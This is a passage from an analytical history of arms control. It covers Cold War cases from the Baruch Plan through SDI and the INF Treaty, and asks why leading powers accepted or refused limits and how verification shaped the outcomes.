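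A better test would be to propose a limit that satellites could check and offer China something it wants. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in China, so checking a limit on silos would not depend entirely on inspectors. Egel and Vaynman point out that American debates usually concentrate on what other countries should give up, while treating missile defence as non-negotiable. Until the United States offers a serious concession, it will be hard to tell whether China objects to any limit or only to one that gives it nothing in return.

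China's growth also made the existing limits between the United States and Russia harder to renew. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the numerical limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The two governments did not formally agree to do so, and President Trump called instead for a new and better treaty.

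Donald Trump had long wanted any new treaty with Russia to include China. A three-way deal would be harder to reach because, as Egel and Vaynman warn, terms acceptable to two of the countries may be unacceptable to the third. Trachtenberg argues that the United States now has to deter two major nuclear powers at once, and that forces sufficient for one may not be enough for both. Limits agreed only with Russia would have held American forces to a level chosen when China's arsenal was far smaller, while leaving China free to keep building.

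## American technical leads and the limits not taken, 1946 to 1986

For most of the Cold War, the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear technology. Four times it proposed, considered or was offered a limit on a new technology that was still scarce or unfinished: the atomic bomb in 1946, the hydrogen bomb between 1949 and 1952, missiles with several warheads around 1970, and space-based missile defence in 1986. None of the limits took effect. Historians can now compare what American officials wrote in private with what happened next. Soviet records are thinner, especially for Stalin's last years, so we often have to infer what Moscow would have accepted.

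### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

In June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had very few. Zaidi and Dafoe count 13 at the end of 1947 (*International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and each now had to tell the commission what kind of control it wanted.

American planning began with a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime bomb laboratory. Their report of March 1946, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report after the two officials who oversaw it, assumed that inspectors alone could not stop a country from misusing its own atomic plants. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. If anyone else began operating such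 a plant, that alone would prove cheating.

The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own territory, no country would be far ahead of the others. This directly addressed the commitment problem, since each side would keep the means to respond if the other broke its word.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch returned most mining to private companies and demanded swift punishment for violators, which no country could block with its veto in the UN Security Council. His plan would begin with a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. In his speech, published in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had,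 but only once an adequate system of control was working, saying that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. Under his plan, every country would sign a ban and destroy its bombs within three months. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, notes that Gromyko wanted the ban to take effect before governments considered how to enforce it. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

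| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey uranium supplies, including the Soviet Union's | Ban atomic bombs and destroy them within three months |
| Later steps | Hand dangerous plants to an international authority, then give up the bombs | Agree on ways to check the ban |
| Protection lost first | Soviet secrecy | The American monopoly |

In July 1946 Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far its research had advanced or how much uranium it had. The United States, he said, was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process after the survey, having given up very little.

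Soviet secrecy protected potential military targets as well as a bargaining position. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but military planners had great difficulty finding targets. Inspectors who located Soviet atomic plants would have solved that problem. Gromyko's plan was just as plainly dangerous to the United States, which would have had no bombs after three months, while a much larger Soviet army remained in Europe and nobody could check what Soviet physicists were doing. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* quotes Truman as refusing to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that other countries could not arm.

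The two governments could in principle have traded in small steps, with the United States dismantling a few bombs for each group of sites the Soviet Union opened, but the exchange would still have been uneven. The United States could have rebuilt its bombs after the Soviet Union had permanently given up the secrecy of its plants' locations. A State Department plan of December 1945 had moved slightly toward such steps by allowing one stage to begin before the previous one was complete.

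Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the Security Council veto. Dean Acheson, one of the officials behind the original report, thought this was a mistake because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to threaten war, and a vote there would make little difference.

Neither government seems to have expected success for long, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. According to *Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, Gromyko told a committee that July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which he said could never guarantee peace. By October, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation was warning Moscow that it appeared to oppose any verification. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system,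 where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes these exchanges but does not take Stalin's approval as a sign that he wanted an agreement. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. The commission endorsed Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the prospect of a Soviet veto ended its chances.

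### A monopoly that ended early

American officials greatly overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1948 that Soviet industry was to American industry as an oxcart was to an automobile. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the forecasts became less accurate as analysts worked on them.

| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
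|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, at the earliest mid-1950 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

The analysts had relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little good uranium. They received better evidence in January 1947, when a source at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal, and this much could have produced up to 60 tons of the metal a month. But the analysts did not believe the Soviet Union had enough ore for that, so they concluded that its programme was going badly.

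Some Americans had correctly judged how long the lead might last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime science, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They favoured sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections before an arms race began.

A government that expected to lose its monopoly in 1949 would have had more reason to seek a limit in 1946 than one that expected to keep it until 1953. But a better forecast might not have produced a deal. It could instead have strengthened the case for a preventive attack, which Zaidi and Dafoe think American overconfidence helped to restrain, and it would not have made inspections safer for the Soviet Union.

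The monopoly also became more important after the talks failed. Holloway recounts that in September 1948 Truman endorsed a policy paper that required the United States to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly in a war. The United States kept a large lead in numbers after the monopoly ended, with more than 100 bombs in 1949, when the Soviet Union had barely begun to build its arsenal.

### The hydrogen bomb

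The Soviet test prompted American officials to look for a new lead. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. In October 1949, nobody in the United States knew how to build one. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, urged an intensive effort anyway as "the way to stay ahead".

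The commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, for their opinion. All those present hoped the world could avoid the weapon. The majority wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally, but the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb to be confident in it, and others could probably detect the test.

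In The New York Review of Books in 1982, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, suggested that this idea could have become a ban on thermonuclear tests large enough to send debris into the atmosphere beyond a country's borders. The United States could have detected violations from the debris, as it had detected the Soviet atomic test in 1949. Both sides could have continued theoretical work, so neither would have fallen far behind if the ban collapsed.

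Such a ban met several conditions that make a limit acceptable to a leading state. Cheating would have been visible from outside, and the United States could have resumed work. Bundy cites Herbert York, a physicist and former weapons laboratory director, who compared the two countries' later tests. York concluded that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, it would have had time to develop an equivalent weapon. Meanwhile, its much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected it.

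Verification would still have been harder than Fermi and Rabi's proposal suggested. The National Security Archive notes that in 1949 the United States did not yet have a full detection system that combined debris, seismic and acoustic measurements. Scientists could also have tested some thermonuclear principles in small explosions that looked much like ordinary atomic tests, so the two governments would have had to argue over which tests to allow. A bomb of several megatons, however, would have been very hard to conceal.

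Truman never heard this proposal as a serious option. The military chiefs told him that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint alone would not prevent this. At a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build it. His advisers said yes, and he replied that the United States had no choice.

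Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, giving up the bomb alone or developing it. If the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had tested first, York's technical case would not have protected a president from the political damage. But with a mutual ban, a Soviet test would have broken a public promise, and a president could more easily have defended having tried.

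Several things kept the proposal from reaching him. Supporters of the bomb lobbied, while the advisers accepted strict secrecy and did not. Acheson, by then secretary of state, and Oppenheimer had worked on the 1946 plan and seen the Soviet Union reject it. Oppenheimer warned a colleague that any less strict arms control plan would cause too much dispute within the government to be approved in time. The earlier demand for complete control had made it politically dangerous to suggest a limit that needed no inspectors.

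The idea returned in 1952, when the first test was close. Oppenheimer and Bush were on a State Department disarmament panel. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) also lists Allen Dulles of the CIA, John Dickey of Dartmouth College and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment. Bundy was the panel's secretary, so he was not a neutral historian of the episode. The panel argued for postponing the test and exploring a mutual standstill on thermonuclear testing, because once the United States had tested, the Soviet Union would be unlikely to accept a ban that left it without its own test.

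Bush took this argument to Acheson, who thought the programme had too much momentum to stop. The test was due three days before a presidential election, and the panel thought the next president should be able to decide. Officials also saw little need for a new offer. The State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) described the United States as already having "an unusually favorable position" against the Soviet Union in disarmament diplomacy. When senior officials discussed postponement that October, Defense Secretary Robert Lovett opposed it so strongly that he wanted any papers on the subject destroyed.

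The United States tested a thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952. It exploded with roughly 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb but weighed about 80 tons, far too heavy to use as a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear device in August 1953, "a scant nine months" later in the words of the CIA's historians, quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But that device used a less powerful design. Zaidi and Dafoe date the end of the US lead to November 1955, three years after the American test, when the Soviet Union first tested a design that it could scale up like the American one.

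The theory of refusal explains this case poorly. It predicts that a leading state will reject a freeze when it expects its lead to grow, but the United States feared that the Soviet Union would get the new weapon first. The United States already had a large lead in atomic bombs, and the new weapon threatened to devalue it, much as the *Dreadnought* had devalued Britain's lead in older battleships. A mutual test ban would have preserved the American advantage. Domestic politics, secrecy and distrust better explain why officials did not even study one.

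Distrust persisted after the United States regained its lead. In February 1955, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw nothing to gain from a separate ban on thermonuclear tests. The Soviet Union had not yet tested its more powerful design, so a ban then might have kept it behind.

### Missiles with several warheads

In August 1968, the United States began flight tests of missiles carrying multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. Until then, a missile could attack only one target, even if it carried more than one warhead. A missile with MIRVs could send each warhead to a different target. The Soviet Union first flight-tested a comparable system in 1973, so the American lead was about five years.

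American officials wanted MIRVs partly because the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow. Earlier plans had relied on decoys, which might not fool a defence. A heavy attack with MIRVs was certain to overwhelm any defence then feasible, according to a history from the National Academies. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add warheads. The United States had stopped adding missiles, but MIRVs let it attack more targets from the same silos and submarines.

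Critics in Congress saw that there was little time left to stop MIRVs. Radars and listening posts outside the Soviet Union could observe missile tests, so a ban on testing MIRVs would have been fairly easy to check. Once a country had finished testing, satellites could still count its missiles but not the warheads on each one. Senator Edward Brooke led a campaign for a mutual halt, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to ask President Nixon to propose suspending further deployment of strategic weapons.

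Later that month, the two governments exchanged proposals in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT):

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors | Required | Not included |

Each side's proposal suited its own position. Under the American proposal, the United States, which had already tested MIRVs, could have built and stored them, while the Soviet Union, which had not, could not have developed a reliable system. Under the Soviet proposal, the Soviet Union could have caught up through testing, while the United States would have had to stop production with no reliable way to detect secret Soviet production.

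The Pentagon argued that inspectors were necessary, but demanding them made agreement even less likely, because the Soviet Union had never allowed foreign inspectors at its missile sites. Some officials also claimed that the Soviet Union was closer to having MIRVs than it appeared. Its large SS-9 missile had carried three warheads in tests, and they seemed to land in a pattern that matched the spacing of American missile silos. CIA analysts correctly doubted that the Soviet Union could aim the warheads separately.

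According to the National Security Archive, Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were most concerned about Soviet land-based missiles and hoped to link arms talks to Soviet help in Vietnam and elsewhere. They could keep MIRVs, an American strength, while negotiating over those missiles, a Soviet strength.

The United States deployed its first missiles with MIRVs in June 1970, two months after the exchange of proposals. In 1972, the SALT I agreements limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The accompanying ABM Treaty restricted missile defences so tightly that penetrating them was no longer a strong reason to have MIRVs, but by then the programme was well under way.

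The Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs in the mid-1970s. Its missiles were larger than the American ones, so they could carry more warheads. The Minuteman III carried three, while the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry ten. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 SS-18 launchers, enough for 3,080 warheads, or almost three for each American land-based missile launcher. By the late 1970s, American strategists worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the American missiles on land.

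MIRVs, which the United States had developed first, had therefore given the Soviet Union an advantage in one important part of the balance. In December 1974, Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970.

His regret was reasonable, but it may overstate the missed opportunity. Missile submarines protected the United States even if its land-based missiles were vulnerable. A fair halt would also have been much easier before August 1968, while neither country had flight-tested MIRVs. By 1970, a test ban would have required the Soviet Union to accept a permanent disadvantage. The United States could still have dropped its demand for inspectors and offered to ban production as well as testing, but it never found out whether such an offer would have worked.

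Steven Weber's *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.–Soviet Arms Control* (1991) compares the negotiations over missile defences, MIRVs and anti-satellite weapons. Only the talks on missile defences led to a treaty limit. The two rivals distrusted each other in all three cases, so distrust alone cannot explain why only one negotiation succeeded.

### Reykjavik and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1983, President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its planners hoped to defend the United States by destroying nuclear missiles in flight, partly with lasers and interceptors based in space. The United States led the Soviet Union in computing, sensors and much of the other technology involved, but neither country had anything close to a working missile defence.

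Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They came close to agreeing to halve their long-range nuclear forces within five years and to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. Reagan proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles in the five years after that, while Gorbachev wanted to eliminate bombers and other strategic weapons too. At one point, both said they were willing to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

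Gorbachev made the whole package depend on limits to SDI. For ten years, both countries would continue to observe the ABM Treaty and would confine research and testing of space-based defences to laboratories. Reagan accepted the ten years but not the laboratory restriction. He thought the treaty allowed broader testing, and he wanted both countries to be free to deploy defences when the period ended.

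Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory, partly because he had promised the American people not to give it up. He also saw a defence as insurance in case someone cheated or a madman acquired missiles, and compared it to the gas masks that countries kept after banning the use of poison gas. By some participants' accounts, his adviser Richard Perle warned that a laboratory limit would kill the programme, while George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, were willing to accept it.

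The Soviet Union feared that even an imperfect missile defense might stop the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike. Reagan replied that the United States would share the technology, so neither country would have an advantage.

According to the declassified records of the meeting, Gorbachev did not take the offer to share SDI seriously. He pointed out that the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery, and said that sharing SDI would be a "second American revolution".

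Gorbachev's doubt that the United States would share its missile defense technology illustrates the commitment problem. Reagan may have been sincere, but he would have left office long before the system was ready. A later president would have had to give a rival some of the country's most valuable military technology just when keeping it would bring the greatest advantage. Sharing the designs could also have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat the system, so a future government would have had a respectable reason to refuse, and the Soviet Union could not have forced it to comply.

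The laboratory limit would have been only partly verifiable. Satellites and radars could have observed tests in space, but neither country could easily have checked the other's laboratories. This gap was less serious because a space-based shield would have needed many visible tests before anyone could rely on it. Much of the early research could have continued in laboratories. A 1987 study by the American Physical Society estimated that scientists would need at least a decade of intensive research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons were suitable for missile defence.

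The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI over its first decade and never deployed the shield. In 1993, the Clinton administration ended the programme in its original form and turned to defences against shorter-range missiles. Judged by what SDI produced, Reagan gave up very large arms reductions for an advantage the United States never gained.

But Gorbachev soon dropped his condition. Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, argued that the Soviet Union could overwhelm a shield much more cheaply than the United States could build one. In February 1987, Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty that December. In 1991 they signed START, which covered long-range weapons, without a laboratory limit. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes START as a victory for the American idea of nuclear stability over the Soviet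 one.

Supporters of SDI have therefore credited it with making reductions possible. De Wolf, writing before START was complete, argued that progress on arms control had improved since the programme began. The timing fits this argument, but Gorbachev also had strong economic and political reasons to cut military spending. If the threat of SDI had been decisive, he probably would not have dropped his demand while the programme continued.

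Reagan also might not have been able to deliver the larger bargain. The talk of eliminating ballistic missiles alarmed allied governments, which relied on American nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. The American military would have wanted expensive new forces in return, and the Senate would have had to approve a treaty. The failure to agree at Reykjavik more likely delayed agreed cuts by a few years than prevented a world without nuclear weapons.

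### Whether Moscow would have refused or cheated

In each case, defenders of American policy can argue that a more generous offer would have failed. Their argument is strongest for the Stalin years. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own atomic bomb. Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued in either case.

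Sakharov's judgement counts more against the majority of Oppenheimer's committee, who wanted the United States to hold back alone, than against Fermi and Rabi, who favoured a mutual test ban. Stalin could have signed such a ban and continued to work in secret, but he could not have tested a large bomb without alerting the United States, so the ban did not depend on his good intentions. If he had refused to sign, the United States would have lost a few months at most.

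The Soviet Union cheated on some agreements. After signing the 1972 convention against biological weapons, it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. It also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one, and admitted the violation in 1989. Critics accused it of breaking SALT I as well. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* describes how the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency tried to answer these charges in a 1978 report to the Senate.

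The two proven Soviet violations had very different consequences. The biological weapons convention had no inspections, and much of the programme that violated it stayed hidden for years. American satellites photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, before it was finished, and the Soviet Union eventually dismantled it. A record of cheating is therefore a strong argument against a limit like Gromyko's in 1946, but a weaker one against limits on large tests that other countries could detect.

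The 1958 to 1961 moratorium on nuclear testing gives some idea of what might have happened under a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. The Soviet Union secretly prepared new tests while negotiations continued, then announced in August 1961 that it would resume testing. Its tests that autumn included the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but took until April 1962 to begin a major atmospheric series.

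The United States knew about the Soviet tests immediately, and the delay did not give the Soviet Union a lasting advantage, though critics of test bans could reasonably say that it had used the pause to get a head start. Two years later, both countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water and required no inspectors. The Soviet Union never resumed atmospheric testing.

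### Which refusals hold up

| Limit | American view of the lead | What happened | Could the United States have checked compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | Would probably last into the 1950s | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 | Only with very intrusive inspection |
| Ban on hydrogen bomb tests, 1949–1952 | Might lose the race | The Soviet Union followed after nine months or three years | Yes, for large tests |
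| Ban on MIRV tests, 1969–1970 | Useful and worth keeping | The Soviet Union followed after about five years | Probably, until testing was complete |
| Laboratory limit on SDI, 1986 | Would grow into a working defence | Neither country built the shield | For tests in space, but not for laboratory work |

In 1946, American leaders clearly overestimated how long their lead would last, but they did not always make this mistake. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb because he feared that the Soviet Union would build one. With MIRVs, the more serious mistake was ignoring what would happen after the Soviet Union caught up. With SDI, Reagan overestimated what the technology could do. A leading state can therefore misjudge a limit even if it correctly predicts how long its lead will last.

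The American refusal of Gromyko's plan looks the most rational. The plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was arming, and Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. The Soviet rejection of Baruch's plan was rational for similar reasons. No ordering of disarmament and inspection would clearly have protected both countries, so a more skilful negotiator than Baruch would probably have failed too.

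The failure to propose a ban on hydrogen bomb tests is much harder to defend. Stalin was unlikely to agree, but the United States could have continued its theoretical work while it waited for an answer, and it would have lost little time if he had refused or cheated. Bundy claims only that the government should have examined the ban, not that it would have succeeded.

American policy on MIRVs was also mistaken, even though the Soviet Union shares responsibility for the failure in 1970. The Soviet Union had larger missiles and could copy the technology, so American officials had good reason to expect the Soviets to eventually benefit more. They treated a temporary lead as permanent, and by the time they regretted it, neither country could easily verify a return to single warheads.

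Reagan's refusal is the hardest to judge. Given what scientists knew in 1986, confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years would probably have done it little harm, and he risked losing major arms reductions to avoid that limit. He obtained many of those reductions anyway. But he could not have known that Gorbachev would give way within five months, and a more cautious Soviet leader might have responded to SDI by building more missiles.

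## Leaders that accepted limits, and what made the deals hold

States that are ahead, or soon will be, sometimes accept limits. The United States did so in 1922, while building what would have been the world's strongest battle fleet, and in 1972, when it led in missile defence technology. The Soviet Union did so in 1987, when it had more medium-range missiles than the United States. Each had less to gain from an unlimited race than one would expect from the size of its lead.

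### The Washington Naval Treaty

The American naval programme began in 1916 under President Wilson. *Building a Navy 'Second to None'* (Beiriger, 2017) reports that Wilson told an audience in St Louis that the United States should have "incomparably the greatest navy in the world". He admitted to an alarmed senator that the phrase was an indiscretion, and the printed speech said "most adequate" instead. Congress approved the programme that summer, but the United States postponed much of the work after it entered the First World War.

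By 1921, warship construction was well under way again. On 12 November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 15 unfinished battleships and battlecruisers, along with 15 older battleships. Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), the printed record of the opening speeches, puts the amount already spent on the unfinished ships at more than $330 million. Some were over 80% complete.

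Hughes asked Britain and Japan for similar sacrifices. The Spectator (1921) put the total the three navies would give up at 66 ships, leaving Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. Hughes argued that every new ship would lead a rival to build another, so the race would continue for as long as anyone could afford it.

The final terms appear in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, no country could start building such a ship for ten years. One exception came about because Japan refused to scrap its new battleship *Mutsu*. To preserve the ratio, the United States finished two more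 battleships, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* explain, and Britain could build two.

The United States gave up more than these limits suggest. The table compares the limits with the fleets the three countries would have had by keeping the ships the treaty allowed and finishing the new ones Hughes wanted to cancel. It leaves out eight ships that Japan had planned but not begun.

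| | With the new ships | Ratio | Treaty limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,119,000 tons | 10 | 525,000 tons | 10 |
| Britain | 752,000 tons | 6.7 | 525,000 tons | 10 |
| Japan | 557,000 tons | 5 | 315,000 tons | 6 |

On paper, the United States gave up a future lead of almost 50% over Britain in return for equality. Britain had the largest fleet in 1921, but many of its ships were ageing, and the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes it as being in the weakest bargaining position at the conference. Britain's acceptance is easier to explain than the American decision, because Britain's lead was shrinking.

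Money explains much of the American decision to accept limits. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, note that the United States was in a deep recession and that voters wanted lower military spending. In February 1921, the House of Representatives still passed a naval bill that funded the 1916 programme, which the Otago Daily Times' *Naval Armaments* (1921) expected to make the American fleet larger than Britain's. But by May, Senators William Borah and William King were leading a revolt against naval spending that had stopped all progress in the Senate, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Naval Vote Blocked* (1921). Hughes could probably have got money for some of the ships, but he could not count on it for all of them, or for the larger race that would follow.

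### The Pacific bases

The treaty also froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The United States could not strengthen its bases in Guam or the Philippines, but it could in Hawaii. Britain accepted the same restriction for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several groups of smaller islands. The freeze covered repair facilities and coastal defences as well as new bases.

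A battle fleet needs docks and fuel close to where it fights. Without a major base west of Hawaii, the American fleet would have struggled to attack Japan, even with ten battleships for every six Japanese ones. Japan would have had similar trouble attacking the American mainland. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes the freeze as Japan's reward for accepting the lower ratio.

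Hughes gave up little by making this promise. He believed that Congress would never pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime, and The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* takes the same view. Critics at home were more worried. One of them, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), claimed that Japan had argued over whether the ratio should be ten to six or ten to seven only to distract from its real strategic aim.

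Coe and Vaynman find that the treaty reduced the great powers' spending on large warships for over a decade. But competition moved to cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Hughes had not proposed limits on naval aircraft, because a navy could easily adapt commercial ones. The treaty therefore limited the ships that were easiest to count, while navies kept developing the weapons that would decide the Pacific war.

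### The 1964 freeze and SALT I

In 1964, the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at current levels. The Soviet Union refused the extensive inspections that the United States demanded. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that American officials had doubts about the proposal because they feared that inspectors would learn about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past missile defences. One official later admitted that the inspections were no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians.

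The two countries agreed to a similar freeze in the SALT I talks, which ended in 1972. By then, the United States had dropped its demand for inspectors and was willing to rely on satellites. The negotiators also switched from counting missiles to counting launchers, because satellites could see silos and submarines but could not reliably find missiles stored indoors. Limiting launchers made the agreement easy to check, but it is also why SALT I did nothing to restrain MIRVs.

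Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with the change from failure to success. Satellites explain why the United States stopped insisting on inspectors, but they explain less well why the Soviet Union accepted a freeze, because its relative position had also changed. In 1964 it was well behind in numbers of weapons, and a freeze would have kept it there. By 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States, so a freeze protected that lead. The power-shift account predicts both the Soviet refusal in 1964 and the acceptance in 1972.

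### The ABM Treaty

The same negotiations produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. President Johnson had first suggested such a treaty in the 1960s. He wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences but feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States held back alone.

Nixon had promised voters a missile defence. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, thought that American strengths in computing, electronics and precision manufacturing would eventually let the United States build a far better system than the Soviet Union could. A government that expected its lead to grow should have refused a limit.

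The Senate made that lead look much less certain. In August 1969 it split 50–50 over the first phase of Safeguard, the proposed American system, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie. The close vote helped persuade Laird and Packard to support low limits for both countries. The treaty let each country defend two sites, which they later reduced to one.

The terms also protected some of the American lead. Each country could continue research and some testing, and could withdraw if it decided its "supreme interests" were at risk. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that these terms helped unite a divided administration. Officials who thought missile defences were inherently dangerous got strict limits immediately, while those who wanted to build them could treat the treaty as a way to restrain the Soviet Union until Congress was willing to provide more money.

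These freedoms made cheating harder to detect. Under a total ban, any test of a missile defence would have been a violation. Because the treaty allowed some tests, negotiators had to write detailed rules on radar power and anti-aircraft missile tests so that neither country could quietly turn its air defences into missile defences. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep their own programme.

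### The INF Treaty

The Soviet Union's lead in medium-range missiles was shrinking by the time it gave them up. Its main weapon was the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach targets throughout western Europe. In late 1983, the United States began stationing new missiles there. One of them, the Pershing II, was designed to strike so quickly that Soviet leaders would have very little warning. Continuing the race would therefore have made the Soviet Union less safe, even though it was still ahead in numbers.

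Verification was difficult because mobile launchers could move at night and hide from satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", with access to almost any site connected with missiles. People in the debate nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would also have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. American officials then considered what else those inspectors might see, including stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes, and the CIA recommended having no inspectors at all.

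The final inspection rules were narrower. Inspectors could count missiles at the start, watch their destruction, confirm that bases had closed and make short-notice visits to agreed sites. Each country could also monitor the exit of one missile factory in the other. The Soviet factory posed a problem because it made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. Opening every container would have shown which missile was inside, but it would also have revealed too much about the SS-25.

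Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed an X-ray device that measured a missile's second stage while the missile stayed inside its container. The second stage differed between the banned and permitted types, so inspectors could identify a banned missile without seeing much else. The Soviet Union took the remaining risk of disclosure seriously enough to complain later that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

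Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the general staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see the poor state of Soviet divisions, which he called "all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the military had opposed inspections mainly to hide its own weaknesses. Soviet negotiators even offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, which was more access than the United States wanted. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of these offers were bluffs.

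Soviet leaders were already becoming less afraid of inspectors, so the American scanner cannot be the whole explanation. The scanner and the reduced fear both eased the trade-off between transparency and security. But safer inspections would probably not have been enough for the Soviet Union to accept limits if it had expected its lead to grow.

Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide a few missiles. A complete ban made this less worrying because a single missile seen in the open would prove cheating, so the owner could not test it or train with it without a large risk of being caught. Under a ceiling, a satellite photograph of one missile would prove a violation only if someone could also count all the others.

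### How the agreements limited the gains from cheating

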